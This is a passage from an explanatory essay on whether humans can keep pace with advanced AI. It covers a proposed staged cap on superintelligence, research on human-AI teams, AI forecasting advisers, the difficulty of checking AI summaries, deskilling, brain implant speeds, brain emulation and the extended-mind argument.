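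On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They would raise it in stages, as companies showed they could control the systems at each stage. Their proposal differs greatly from the gentle singularity Altman described the year before, in which people would get used to each step. UA.News notes that he and Brockman didn't say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

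A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely words. Pachocki concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. A more basic difficulty is that even small language models predicted the next piece of a text better than people did in a 2022 study, though those models were worse at almost everything else. So perplexity may help show which of two models is more capable, but it is a poor measure of how far either is ahead of people.

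Google has not announced a similar delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that waited two years on its own would lose the lead long before its rivals had to follow any rule.

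## Could people keep up by relying on machines or joining with them?

If nobody slows AI down enough, people could still try to keep up by using AI to help them. A minister with 10,000 pages of technical reports to read could ask an AI to summarise them, explain the parts she doesn't follow and warn her about anything urgent. A more ambitious idea is to enlarge the human mind with better tools, brain implants or a copy of the brain that runs on a computer.

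### Do people and AI make good teams?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. The paper compares these results using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

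The result depended on which one that was. When people were stronger, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

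Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people can tell when to trust an AI only if they are good at the task themselves. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. This gets harder to achieve as the AI gets more accurate. An AI that is right 73% of the time is wrong in 27% of cases, so the person has to find cases where its mistakes are nearly twice as common as usual. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person has to find cases where they are fifty times as common.

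Newer studies of generative AI have found similar results. They matter because most of the earlier experiments, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, used simple systems that sorted things into categories, so their results might not have applied to modern language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI and find that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that takes an average person past about 70% of people who work unaided. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

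Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains for people, although they made no significant difference in the older experiments. These are only correlations, and the studies differed in many other ways.

Some results differ from the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with a language model's help did about 10% better than either people or the model alone, though the experiment covered only three scenarios. In a trial with management consultants, those who used AI on a task chosen to be beyond its ability were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites this trial as evidence that AI can hurt performance on hard tasks.

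An adviser that warns people has to help them forecast, and the evidence that AI can do this is mixed. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those with a leading model were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no predictions. One of the two leading assistants had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates, yet it helped about as much as the other. One unusual question explains part of this similarity. Without it, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other by 41%. Even so, people can evidently benefit from an adviser without being able to tell whether its advice is good.

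*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which experts and language models predicted how well new ventures would do. Averaging the best expert's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone. The combined predictions might have been better if the expert had been able to discuss them with the model.

### Who checks the summary?

The minister can understand a two-page summary, but to know whether it is accurate, she would have to compare it with the reports. She asked for help because she couldn't get through or follow them. If she asks a second AI to check the first, she needs a reason to trust the second. She already had to trust the people who wrote the reports, and now she has to trust the summary as well.

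People often rely on advisers they can't check themselves, such as surgeons, because other experts can object. Scalable oversight is meant to provide a similar safeguard for machine advice, but the only experts able to follow the evidence might be machines too.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself a summary of this kind. AI agents collected 15,495 records, chose 2,403 papers to read in full, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked more. A sample of 30 can't rule out a fair number of mistakes, because even if the agents got one paper in ten wrong, there would be a 4% chance of finding no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make similar errors. Still, this is a reasonable way to deal with too much reading, because a person can understand any one of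 the papers.

People who rely on an AI for warnings would learn quickly if it warned them too often, but much more slowly if it warned them too seldom. Suppose an AI reads a million contracts and flags 20 as dangerous. A lawyer can read those 20 and find any false alarms. To find a dangerous contract that the AI missed, she would have to go through the other 999,980 or get lucky with a sample.

### What happens to people's own skills?

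People can catch an adviser's mistakes only if they know the subject, and relying on the adviser may stop them from learning it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which AI raised people's immediate performance but left their later unaided performance flat or lower. In one of these, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than those without one, but scored 17% lower on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers had no such drop.

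Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, while those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67%.

How people use AI seems to matter more for their skills than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Once the analysis accounted for initial ability and effort, people who had asked for help more often improved no less than the others. Those who put more work into solving the puzzles themselves improved most, though they might have improved more anyway.

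Experts may lose skills too. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, discusses a study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the drop suggests a loss of skill but doesn't prove it.

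None of this proves that AI is eroding skills across whole professions. AI companies can see how much people use their products but not what they learn from them. Losing a skill also matters little when the machine's work is easy to check. Few people can still do long division quickly, but anyone who doubts a calculator can use another one. The loss matters much more when a person's job is to notice the machine's mistakes. If doctors become worse at finding growths, they will also become worse at spotting the ones that AI misses.

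### Amplifying intelligence

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more hopeful about what machines do to people's abilities. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he argued that people think with their language, tools, methods and training as well as their brains, and that engineers can improve the whole system. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. If all pencils were like that, he suggested, people would have written less and thought differently. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse, and it used each tool it built to build better ones, which was a human version of recursive self-improvement.

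Vinge called this approach "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. In 1993 he thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, an idea Kasparov later promoted.

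Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he came to doubt it. Amplifying only a few people might create a sinister elite. Humans also have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, and a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder because it lacks that history.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines through tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels. These will add artificial intelligence to the natural kind, and the artificial part will grow until it does most of the thinking. If that happened, people wouldn't have to keep up with machines, because they would partly be machines. The neuroscientist David Linden objects that the spaces in the brain are too small for such robots to move through. He also thinks Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it, and that only the data collection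 is speeding up enormously.

### How fast are brain implants?

Brain–computer interfaces are the closest existing technology to Kurzweil's merger. In those designed for speech, surgeons place electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the mouth. The patient tries to speak, a program translates the brain's signals into likely speech sounds, and a language model turns those into words.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, who used this kind of brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He produced almost two million words with it, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. He judged 92% of his sentences, including those he had corrected himself, to be at least mostly correct.

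In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people typed by trying to move their fingers. The faster one, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. In October 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong. That result comes from only one person, and according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what the test involved.

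The table compares these speeds with ordinary typing and speech, using Zheng and Meister's rate of about one bit per character of English. The figures for smartphone typing, conversation and the 2023 record come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of implant trials.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
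| Implant, attempted typing (March 2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home (June 2026) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, attempted speech, Neuralink (October 2026) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

Brain implants that move a cursor have improved a good deal. Scientific American reported an earlier record of 3.7 bits a second, and Neuralink says one participant has exceeded ten, slightly more than the eight to ten that able-bodied people manage with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Paradromics, a competitor, claims more than 200 bits a second, but it measured this before trying the device in people.

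These speech implants are a great help to people who have lost the ability to speak, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with one than by talking. Because the implant detects attempts to speak, it can't produce words faster than someone can try to say them.

### Would a faster connection help people understand?

Musk expects far higher speeds. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he suggested that implants might reach a megabit a second within five years. He added that other people would also need implants to take in information at that rate.

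An implant would probably not be enough. People already use only about ten of the billion or so bits a second that their senses collect. At that rate, they would need nearly 28 hours to use one second of input from an implant running at Musk's megabit a second. A student can see a page of a physics textbook almost instantly but may still need the whole evening to understand it, so sending the page straight into her brain would save only the time she spends looking at it.

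The implants described above also mostly send information out of the brain, and sending it in is harder. Neuralink's planned vision implant would at first give blind people pictures about as detailed as those in an early Atari game. Vinge thought a very fast connection might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, so that the brain could grow around it. He proposed trying this in animals, but the method would not help people who are already adults.

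An implant could speed up understanding if it did some of the thinking. In November 2026 a Neuralink participant used his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that this was a prototype, with no published data on how well it worked. The agent is still an adviser, and the participant has the same difficulty checking its work as someone who types instructions.

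A closer connection might make checking harder. If a future implant could put a conclusion directly into someone's mind, the conclusion might feel like her own idea, and she would have less reason to question it. People already trust some conclusions without knowing how they reached them, as when they recognise a friend's face. But they have had years of feedback on whether they recognise faces correctly, and they would not have that for a machine's theory of economics.

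### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer simulation of it. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to see every connection between its cells, work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the result on a computer. Kurzweil estimated that the simulation would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second and would be possible by around 2040. Large AI data centres can already do that many simple calculations a second, so if his estimate is roughly right, computing power isn't the main obstacle.

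Scanning is much further behind. By 2024 researchers had mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A detailed scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, and the whole brain has more than a million times that volume.

A map also doesn't show how the cells behave. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

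If emulation did work, and the copy ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it could do a year's reading in about nine hours. That speed would help with the limits of pace and volume, at least for the copy. But, like Vinge's speeded-up dog, the copy probably still couldn't grasp an idea that was beyond the original.

### Would an enlarged mind still be human?

In 1998 Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. If so, an implant that a person constantly uses and trusts could be part of her mind, and she would understand whatever it understood. People also change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, yet we still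 consider them the same people. On this view, a person who gradually enlarged her mind until she could follow a superintelligence's ideas would still be human, and would have absorbed those ideas.

If a mind keeps growing until it is vastly greater than it was, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Control is another problem. Otto decides what to write in his notebook and what to do with it, but if the artificial part of a mind did nearly all the thinking, the biological part might resemble the human partner of a modern chess engine, who is still on the team and no longer affects the moves. One could test this by switching off the biological part and seeing whether the decisions changed. If they didn't, it would be more accurate to say that a machine had replaced the person.

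I think the argument for replacement gets stronger as the artificial part gets more capable, because people are bad at knowing when to overrule something that is usually right. An implant that chose someone's career and politics would threaten her identity, unlike one that helped her remember names.

Even if enlarged minds counted as human, most people might not want an implant or be able to afford one. Vinge hoped that people with enlarged minds would treat everyone else kindly. But people with ordinary minds would find them as hard to follow as a superhuman machine, and would have to share elections and courts with them.
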